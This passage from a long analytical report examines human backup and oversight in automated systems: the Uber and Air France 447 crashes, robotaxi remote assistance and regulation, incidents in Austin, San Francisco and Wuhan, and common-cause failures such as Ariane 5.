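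Uber had built in the one-second pause because it feared false alarms would cause violent braking. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software drove. If even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the damage. In all these choices, Uber relied on the operator to notice the danger.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. According to its figures, the car was 74 metres (243 feet) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, travelling at 20 metres a second. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 22 metres. An operator who had seen the woman at that moment could have waited 2.6 seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

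The alert came far too late to help. The fastest average takeover time in the 129 studies Zhang reviewed was 0.69 seconds, more than three times the warning this operator received. To intervene in time, she had to notice the hazard herself, on a route that Uber's cars had already driven about 50,000 times.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely reviewed its recordings of operators. Mackworth's findings suggest that another operator would eventually have stopped watching closely too, even without a phone.

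### Air France 447, June 2009

Air France Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris when ice crystals apparently blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The co-pilot on the right takes control and raises the nose. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
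| 0:11 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speed readings |
| 0:31 | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The co-pilot on the right continues to pull the nose up |
| 1:32 | The co-pilot on the left takes control. The other takes it back almost at once, without saying so |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. Within seconds, the stall warning stops, although the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
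| About 2:12 | The co-pilot on the right lowers the nose, and the warning starts again |
| About 3:42 | Both co-pilots move their controls at the same time |
| 4:23 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea |

All 228 people aboard died. The engines and control surfaces had worked throughout.

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the remedy is to lower the nose. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected the readings that triggered the stall warning, so it stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, as if lowering the nose had caused the stall.

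The co-pilot took the controls at once, so this takeover was excellent by the measure used in driving studies, but the crew did not understand what was happening. French investigators concluded that the pilots probably never recognised that they had lost only their airspeed readings, and never realised that they were stalling. The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable speed readings there.

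The designers had classed the loss of airspeed readings as no worse than "major" because they assumed pilots would keep control, diagnose the fault and follow a written procedure. The FAA makes a similar assumption when it lets analysts treat a crew's response to a clear warning as certain. In this accident, the crew's response turned a fault that lasted about a minute into the loss of the aircraft, so the designers' assumption had left most of the risk out of the classification.

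### Measured effects of the remedies

Driver-monitoring cameras can detect closed eyes or a long glance at a phone. After the Tempe accident, Uber added real-time monitoring and brought back the second operator. Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to keep checking that its driver is available, for example by tracking blinks and head movements. This should catch sleeping drivers, who are among the slowest to take over.

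Driver monitoring cannot establish that a person is ready to act. Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When the car then failed to react to a stationary vehicle or a large bag in its path, 21 people crashed while looking at the obstacle. Many had expected the car to avoid it, even though the researchers had explained the car's limits.

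Adding sound or vibration to an alert shortened takeovers by 1.41 seconds in Zhang's data. Further refinements have shown less benefit. Alerts that indicate the direction of the hazard did not shorten the average takeover, and Weaver and DeLucia found that giving drivers extra information did not improve their performance. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to escalate its takeover request within four seconds if the driver does not respond, and to stop showing films and other distractions on built-in screens as soon as the request begins. The screen rule does not cover handheld phones, which delay takeovers by more than a second. Zhang and colleagues would ban handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

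Warning people earlier is probably more valuable than refining the alert. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers received a 60-second countdown and took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds, so most had ample time left. At 130 km/h, however, a minute's notice requires the car to identify the problem more than two kilometres ahead. It can do this for the end of its approved route or for mapped roadworks, but rarely for a crash that has just happened.

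**Regular manual practice.** Drivers who had taken over once before were about a second faster the next time, but both takeovers usually happened in the same experiment, so the benefit might fade over the three years between real requests. The evidence from pilots covers longer periods. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew less accurately, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

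However, practice at steering is not enough. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. The crew of Flight 447 needed that second kind of skill, so training should include confusing failures as well as routine manual flying. Most drivers of Level 3 cars still get plenty of ordinary driving practice on other roads, but no practice at working out why an automated system has disengaged.

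### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Carmakers have withdrawn the best-known Level 3 systems from their new models. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the 2026 S-Class, according to the trade publication WardsAuto. The American version worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, while the German version worked at up to 95 km/h (59 mph). Drive Pilot was the only system for privately owned cars in the United States that let drivers take their eyes off the road, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*.

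BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024 as a €6,000 option and dropped it from the updated 7 Series in 2026, heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported. BMW cited low demand and limited benefit to customers. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, had already shelved its AutoDrive system in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable.

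Other projects continue. General Motors plans to launch an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then extend it to large SUVs and pickups (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has a permit to test Level 3 cars in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver them in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). Mercedes intends to return with a version that works at up to 81 miles an hour.

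The companies cited costs, regulation and weak demand, so the withdrawals are not evidence that drivers failed to take over. But the limits of human backup help explain the costs. Mercedes's replacement for Drive Pilot is a Level 2 system. WardsAuto reported that the company would mainly have to add spare steering, braking and power systems to make it Level 3. The driver cannot substitute for this equipment, because the car needs it during the ten-second wait and for any automatic stop. A Level 3 buyer therefore pays for much of the hardware of a driverless car but must still stay awake to take over.

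## Remote assistance

A driverless taxi has no driver to alert. When it encounters something it cannot interpret, it can send a question to a person in an operations centre, possibly on another continent. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator and critic of the industry, asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how this works. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) likened the job to that of a dispatcher advising a human truck driver. Waymo rejected Markey's comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. A Waymo helper answers one car's question, usually within seconds, and then waits for a question from any other car.

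### From question to answer

In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a robotaxi reaches roadworks where the cones form an unusual pattern. The car sends a question, such as which lane the cones are meant to close, and software assigns it to an available helper trained in that type of question. The helper sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D image of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The helper can then answer yes or no, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

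Before acting, the car compares the helper's answer with what its sensors now detect. Waymo's reply to Markey cites a video in which a helper suggests a route and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that route. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, the car stops and sends its own plan along with the question, and the helper approves the plan or suggests a different one.

Waymo's cars sometimes send a question to a remote helper even when they could confidently proceed without an answer. They keep analysing the scene in the meantime, and in most cases they resolve the question before the helper answers. The car therefore often doesn't have to wait, but helpers spend some of their time on questions that no longer matter.

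A vehicle also needs a fallback for when remote assistance is unavailable or fails. If nobody answers, Aurora's trucks would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A Motional car stays where it is until field staff arrive if a remote helper cannot get it moving.

Helpers also deal with the aftermath of collisions. In Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stationary cars near her school. She had minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A helper in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, by contrast, had started to pull over before any Cruise remote staff connected. However, Waymo told Markey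 that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not a helper confirms, so the Santa Monica car's wait in its lane may not be typical.

### Advice and remote driving

Six of the seven companies told Markey that their remote staff only give advice. Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops on a fast road without getting fully onto the shoulder, a specially trained team in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

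Tesla lets its remote helpers do more, according to its reply to Markey. They can advise a car, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, or restart its systems. If all that fails, they can drive it themselves. They can take over only when the car is stationary or nearly so, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for a recovery crew.

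Remote driving has an advantage over remote assistance when a car's software has badly misread its surroundings, because the software may reject good advice, while a remote driver could still move the car. But a remote driver also has to notice hazards, such as a child running into the road, through a camera and a mobile network. Under remote assistance, the car's software still has to detect those hazards.

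Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though they are not full teleoperators. When a helper's answer sets a stopped car moving, the helper has made the most important driving decision of that moment. Whether the helper is advising or driving affects how fast they have to react, but it has little bearing on how much harm a wrong answer can do.

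### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one helper for every 43 cars in the fleet, and somewhat fewer cars in service per helper, since some are always charging or being cleaned. The 70 include the Event Response Team, senior staff who handle collisions, police and towing.

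*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,000 cars by October 2026 and that Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 4,000 cars would need about 93 helpers on duty, and 20,000 would need about 467. Waymo expects to need fewer because software improvements have reduced requests per mile.

Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year. Such ratios are hard to compare across companies, because a company with few assistants per vehicle may have very capable cars or may let its cars wait longer for help.

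Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help, but its staffing limits how often they can. With 70 people on duty at all times, helpers work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo was providing just over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride could use at most about 106 seconds of a helper's time on average. If an answer takes 20 seconds, helpers could answer no more than about five questions per ride. The true number is probably much lower, because helpers need some idle time to be able to answer quickly.

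That idle time is essential when many cars request help at once. If all 3,000 cars sent a request in the same minute, each helper would have 43 to answer, and the last car would wait about 14 minutes. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused such a surge. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its helpers are and can take robotaxis out of service if necessary. This is a sensible precaution against a gradual build-up, but it would do less for cars already on the road when a surge began.

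Too little work can also be a problem, as Mackworth's vigilance experiment suggests. A steady queue of questions should keep helpers more alert than Mackworth's observers were, but helpers will get fewer questions as the cars improve. The companies organise shifts very differently. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour day or night shifts, while those at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

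### Senator Markey's inquiry

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues for federal rules and usually interprets the companies' answers in the least favourable way. The answers are still useful because they let people outside the industry compare the companies for the first time.

| Company | Where its helpers work | One-way delay in milliseconds | Direct control |
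|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the helper, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 in the United States, 250 abroad | Prompts at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | No |

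All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was not material to judging its cars, because the cars withdraw most questions themselves. Its objection to the raw number is reasonable, but Markey had also asked what share of requests led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan, which would be a much better measure of how far the cars depend on people. Motional disclosed only that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This shows that the cars improved at one task, but not whether they now ask for help less often.

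Markey's office also criticised Waymo for being the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants overseas. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in two cities in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo replied that these workers have clean driving records, pass drug and English tests, learn the road rules of the places they serve, and retrain every six months. Waymo reserves crashes and other complex events for staff in the United States.

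A foreign licence is weak evidence that a remote assistant knows American road rules. An American licence is not strong evidence of skill at remote assistance either, because driving tests don't involve judging a scene on a screen. Error rates for each type of question would be better evidence than licences, but the companies haven't published them.

### When delay matters

A message takes 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and Waymo's overseas centres, and in that time a car travelling at 30 mph covers about 3.4 metres. A remote driver's braking would be delayed twice, because both the video and the command to brake arrive late. The table is based on a driver reaction time of one second.

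| Speed | Distance covered in 250 ms | Distance before braking starts, driver aboard | The same with a remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.2 m | 0.9 m | 1.3 m |
| 10 mph | 1.1 m | 4.5 m | 6.7 m |
| 30 mph | 3.4 m | 13.4 m | 20.1 m |
| 65 mph | 7.3 m | 29.1 m | 43.6 m |

Delay also makes steering harder. A remote driver who sees the car drifting left turns the wheel to the right, sees no change for half a second and turns it further. By the time the video shows the first correction, the driver has steered too far and the car starts to drift right. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's 10 mph limit reduces how far the car travels during a delay, and its software checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands. But without a figure for Tesla's delay, outsiders cannot tell how much safety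 margin the limit leaves.

Advice is much less sensitive to network delay than remote driving is. Suppose a helper takes eight seconds to study a scene and reply. The network accounts for 0.5 seconds of that if the helper is overseas and 0.3 seconds if they are in the United States. A pedestrian walks about 11 metres in eight seconds, but only 30 centimetres in the 0.2 seconds saved by using a domestic centre. The answer goes out of date mainly because of the helper's thinking time, so the car must check the scene again before it moves.

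Markey's office argues that Waymo's overseas delay, which is two-thirds longer than its domestic one, refutes the company's claim that physical distance matters less than the route through the network. The longer delay is a weak argument against overseas helpers if they only give advice, and the office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The office has a stronger argument about the worst cases, because companies rely on the car to pull over if the connection is slow or drops, and that is not always possible.

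### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice, but an incident three weeks before he wrote to them casts doubt on this.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for such a bus on a street like this one, which has no central divider. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed:

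1. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another passenger vehicle passed, in the lane to the Waymo's right.
4. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.
6. A passenger vehicle behind the Waymo followed it.

Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. Only the Waymo stopped first, and it would have obeyed the law if it had waited until the bus left.

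Markey's office asks whether the helper had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems likely to explain the answer. The helper was in Michigan, and the stop arms were out both before the question and after the answer, so a delay of a fraction of a second should have made no difference. The NTSB has not yet determined the reason for the answer. The helper may have misread the video, misunderstood the question or answered in haste.

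The car's own check failed to prevent the mistake, probably because the car had nothing to compare the answer with. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. In Austin, the car had requested help because it was uncertain what the scene meant. The lane ahead was presumably clear, so a collision check would not have stopped the car from moving off.

The layer formula does not fit this kind of request, because the car had already taken the safe course by not passing the bus. The helper could confirm that decision or override it, but could not make it safer.

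Suppose stopped cars send remote helpers 10,000 requests to check whether a bus ahead is loading children, and in 2,000 cases it is. If helpers wrongly clear the car once in every 200 of those cases, ten cars pass a loading bus. None would have done so if every car had waited. In return, the helpers save 8,000 cars from waiting behind a parked bus, perhaps for hours. This greatly benefits traffic and passengers, and a stationary car can itself be a hazard, but a company should not count the helpers' answers as a safety backup.

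A better design would make it harder to cancel caution than to confirm it. A car could act on one helper's "Yes" but require a second helper to agree before acting on a "No". If each helper were wrong once in 200 cases and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 40,000. In practice the gain would be smaller, because they would be watching the same video. The car could also stay stopped while its own cameras still indicated a substantial probability of flashing lights or an extended stop arm.

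### Rules for remote staff

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving in real time. It is debatable whether Waymo's 2 mph prompt counts as driving under that definition.

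In California, remote assistants need a valid driving licence and training for each type of request they handle. They must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles has confirmed that a foreign licence is valid, so Waymo can continue to use its staff in the Philippines. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years, with almost no violations on it, and have had no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. Remote drivers of heavy trucks have the same limits on working hours as other truckers, but remote drivers of cars have none.

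The California DMV requires companies to describe how they decide how many remote assistants they need, but it does not set a ratio of staff to cars. Since July 2026, companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Such a rule covers only part of the time it takes to move a car. In Austin, an officer at the scene of a shooting scanned a code on an unresponsive Waymo to contact the company, got into the car after about 30 seconds, and needed nearly another minute to switch off the automation and drive it away (Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026)).

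Under the new rules, companies must report when a car gets stuck in a live lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it remotely. They do not have to report a stop if a helper's advice gets the car moving again, so the reports will not show how often cars request help.

**Germany** defines the job most demandingly. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" who can approve manoeuvres the car proposes and switch it off remotely, but who does not have to watch it continuously. The 2022 implementing regulation called for an engineering or technician's qualification as well as a driving licence. The law also requires the car to refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people, and to bring itself to a minimal risk condition instead. The American companies promise something similar voluntarily. In a case like Austin, the duty to refuse would help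 only if the car recognised the danger to the children.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car that travels with no one on board responsible for it needs a licensed operator. The operator, a company rather than an individual, must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Act leaves most of the detail, including staffing requirements, to later regulations. The government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

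Trial guidelines issued by China's Ministry of Transport in December 2023 allow fully automated taxis to rely on remote safety staff in designated areas, with the city government's consent, if there is at least one such person for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. Pony.ai's target of one person per 30 vehicles is also far from the guideline. Either the company expected the authorities to relax the ratio, or it was counting a different kind of staff.

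A fixed ratio is easy to inspect, but it ignores how often the cars request help. Three unreliable cars can keep one person busier than 40 reliable ones. A limit on waiting time would better reflect what passengers and other road users need, and it would force companies to hire more staff or run fewer cars when requests increase. California has such a limit only for emergency officials, so a robotaxi that stops in a live lane and requests help has no guaranteed response time.

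## Failures that disable several layers at once

The layer formula is correct only if the layers fail independently, and often they don't. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several layers, or several machines, at once. A flooded basement can stop both a building's main generator and the spare beside it. A power cut can make hundreds of robotaxis request help from the same few dozen people at once.

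### The beta factor

Safety engineers often describe this problem with a single number, β, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for nuclear reactors. Take two identical channels, such as two brake controllers, that each fail on a share p of demands. β is the share of those failures whose cause also disables the other channel. Both channels therefore fail from a shared cause with probability βp. Each also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)p, and those failures coincide only by chance. Adding the two gives

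probability that both fail ≈ (1 − β)²p² + βp

Suppose each of two layers fails with probability p = 0.001, and a fraction β = 0.05 of those failures disable both layers at once. Separate failures then coincide about 1 time in a million, and shared failures occur about 50 times in a million. The pair fails about 5 times in 100,000, some fifty times more often than if the layers failed independently.

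| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 20,000 |

The second channel is still worth having because it cuts failures by a factor of about 20. A third channel cuts the remaining failures by only about 2%, whereas halving β would nearly halve them. An owner who can fund only one more improvement should therefore separate the power supplies and cable routes before buying a third controller.

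The model crudely assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel. In real events one channel sometimes keeps working, so a third channel probably helps more than the table suggests. β is also partly a judgement. IEC 61508, the standard for industrial safety systems, includes a checklist for scoring separation, different designs and good maintenance, and the score is converted into a β of roughly 0.5% to 10%. Few plants have had enough joint failures to check the result.

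### Twenty-seven programs and one rocket

In the 1970s and 1980s many engineers hoped to make software failures independent by having separate teams write the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without working together. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program passed an acceptance test, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

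Most of the programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on two inputs. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward inputs, such as three points lying on a straight line.

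Averaged over all pairs, two programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, which corresponds to a β of about 2%. Three randomly chosen programs that voted would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, 19 times less often than one program. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed over 600 times less often than one program.

Critics objected that students solving one small problem were a poor model of professional teams. In 1991, Eckhardt and colleagues reported a later experiment with 20 programs, which also found more joint failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Using several separately written programs does seem safer than using one, but multiplying their failure rates would underestimate how often they fail together.

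Europe's Ariane 5 rocket did not have even this much diversity on its first flight, Flight 501, on 4 June 1996. Two identical units running the same software measured its orientation and movement. About 37 seconds after ignition, the backup unit tried to convert a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with a maximum of 32,767. The value was too large, so the unit shut down. The main unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The flight computer then treated the main unit's error data as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

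The inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the fault to code carried over from Ariane 4. The older rocket built up horizontal speed more slowly, so the value had always fitted. On Ariane 5 the calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The designers had assumed that such an error would come from a random hardware fault, for which the right response is to shut down and let the other unit take over. Because the mistake was in software that both units shared, β was 1 and the second unit gave no protection.

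### Sagan's case against extra backups

Common causes of failure limit how much an extra backup can help. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra backup can also do harm. He was writing about guards at nuclear sites, where each additional guard is one more person who might help a thief. Extra machines can do harm in a similar way. If one engine failure in 1,000 is an explosion that wrecks the aircraft, an aircraft with four engines is about twice as likely to be wrecked this way as one with two.

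People may also work less carefully when they know that someone else is checking. Suppose an inspector working alone misses 10% of faults. Two equally careful inspectors would together miss 1%. If each relaxes and misses 30%, they miss 9% together, hardly better than one working alone. If three inspectors each miss half, they let 12.5% through, which is worse than one working alone.

Sagan also worries that backups encourage people to take more risk. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, some managers took comfort from the second rubber seal behind the first in each booster joint, but the cold on the morning of the launch stiffened both seals.

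The case for redundancy predates Sagan's criticism. Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlapping agencies can make a government more reliable than any of its parts, and airliners have a very good record with duplicated systems. In the beta-factor example, the second channel cut failures twentyfold despite the shared causes. Adding computers also doesn't create the risk of shirking that adding people does. Sagan objected only to the assumption that more backup is always safer. As with false alarms, the harm he describes counts most against later layers, particularly those made up of people who know about one another. Extra checks that a company adds out of caution can also cause this harm, such as one that Waymo had given its robotaxis.

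### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars can do this by themselves, but they sometimes asked a remote helper to confirm that it was safe before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

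Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Signals start to go dark. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble for several hours |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts to bring cars back to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
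| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the parking and return of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Some cars waited at junctions for their answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car, but cautions that this total includes stops in ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage, but it mistakenly treats the number of stops as the number of cars when it refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

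At least three Waymos hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

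The blackout affected almost every layer behind the cars. The cars encountered more situations they could not reliably handle alone, and the helpers received more questions than they could answer. The blackout also jammed the streets that recovery crews had to use, cut power at Waymo's facilities and tied up the hotline. Multiplying the layers' estimated failure rates on ordinary days would have badly underestimated the risk.

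Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost contact with the helpers, because the blackout also hit mobile networks. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith considered this possibility and two others: the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. The company's account supports an overloaded queue, since answers were slow and nearly all the cars later drove on, but it doesn't rule out that some cars also lost their connection.

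Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise accident, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had trouble. At the hearing, the company said it had wanted to get riders to their destinations, and that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. Those are fair reasons to let passengers finish their trips, but weaker reasons to accept new trips while the queue grew for most of an hour.

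Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo manager told the hearing (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo says it now keeps a line of communication open with the city for large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

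Letting cars cross without asking removes the bottleneck, but also removes a human check from the whole fleet at once. If the software misjudges some type of dark junction, every car will now misjudge it. The 7,000 crossings are some reassurance, but even if none went wrong, they would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 2,300. Helpers had also confirmed some of those crossings. The change is still probably right, because the check had started to block ambulances.

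On 9 January, Waymo declined to tell regulators publicly how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It published the number three weeks later.

### How a queue stops a fleet

A queue for help can build quickly. Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blackout, and each sends a question after every two minutes of movement, then waits for the answer. There are 70 helpers, who take 30 seconds per answer.

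At first all 800 cars are moving and send 400 questions a minute, but the helpers can answer only 140, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new questions, so the rate falls until it matches the helpers' 140 a minute, which happens when 280 cars are moving. Another 70 are receiving an answer, and the other 450 are waiting. Each waits 450/140 minutes, or about 3 minutes and 13 seconds. The fleet comes close to this state within about six minutes.

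| Situation | Moving | Being answered | Waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 280 | 70 | 450 | 3 min 13 s |
| Answers take 45 seconds | 187 | 70 | 543 | 5 min 49 s |
| Twice as many helpers | 560 | 140 | 100 | 21 s |
| Cars ask half as often | 560 | 70 | 170 | 1 min 13 s |
| Only 350 cars on the road | 280 | 70 | 0 | None |

These are averages, and random bunching would cause short waits even in the last row.

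With these 70 helpers, a fleet of 350 has as many cars moving as a fleet of 800. The other 450 only lengthen the queue and sit stopped in the road. Withdrawing them would leave just as many cars moving, which supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended the service earlier. Halving the number of questions gets as many cars moving as doubling the staff, and a company can do it by changing its software.

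A real queue can be worse than this one. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If a helper answers a car that is stuck behind another Waymo, the car still cannot move, and the answer may be out of date by the time the road clears. The helper should have answered the car in front first, but that requires software that treats the cars as one traffic jam rather than 450 separate questions. Smith has seen such surges handled poorly elsewhere in the industry, and warns that poor handling can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

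### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

In San Francisco, the cars could still drive but were waiting for permission. In Wuhan, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the city. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some media reports put the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100 and others at 100 or more, and Baidu has not confirmed either figure. Police reported no injuries, though other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

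One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road when his car stopped. He told the Chinese news site Jiemian that customer service did not answer his calls and that the app still showed the trip as active (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). After about 30 minutes, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and the 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

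Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system ended the call each time. He needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, and the rescue crew was then slow to arrive, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), an ifeng news report on the service's return.

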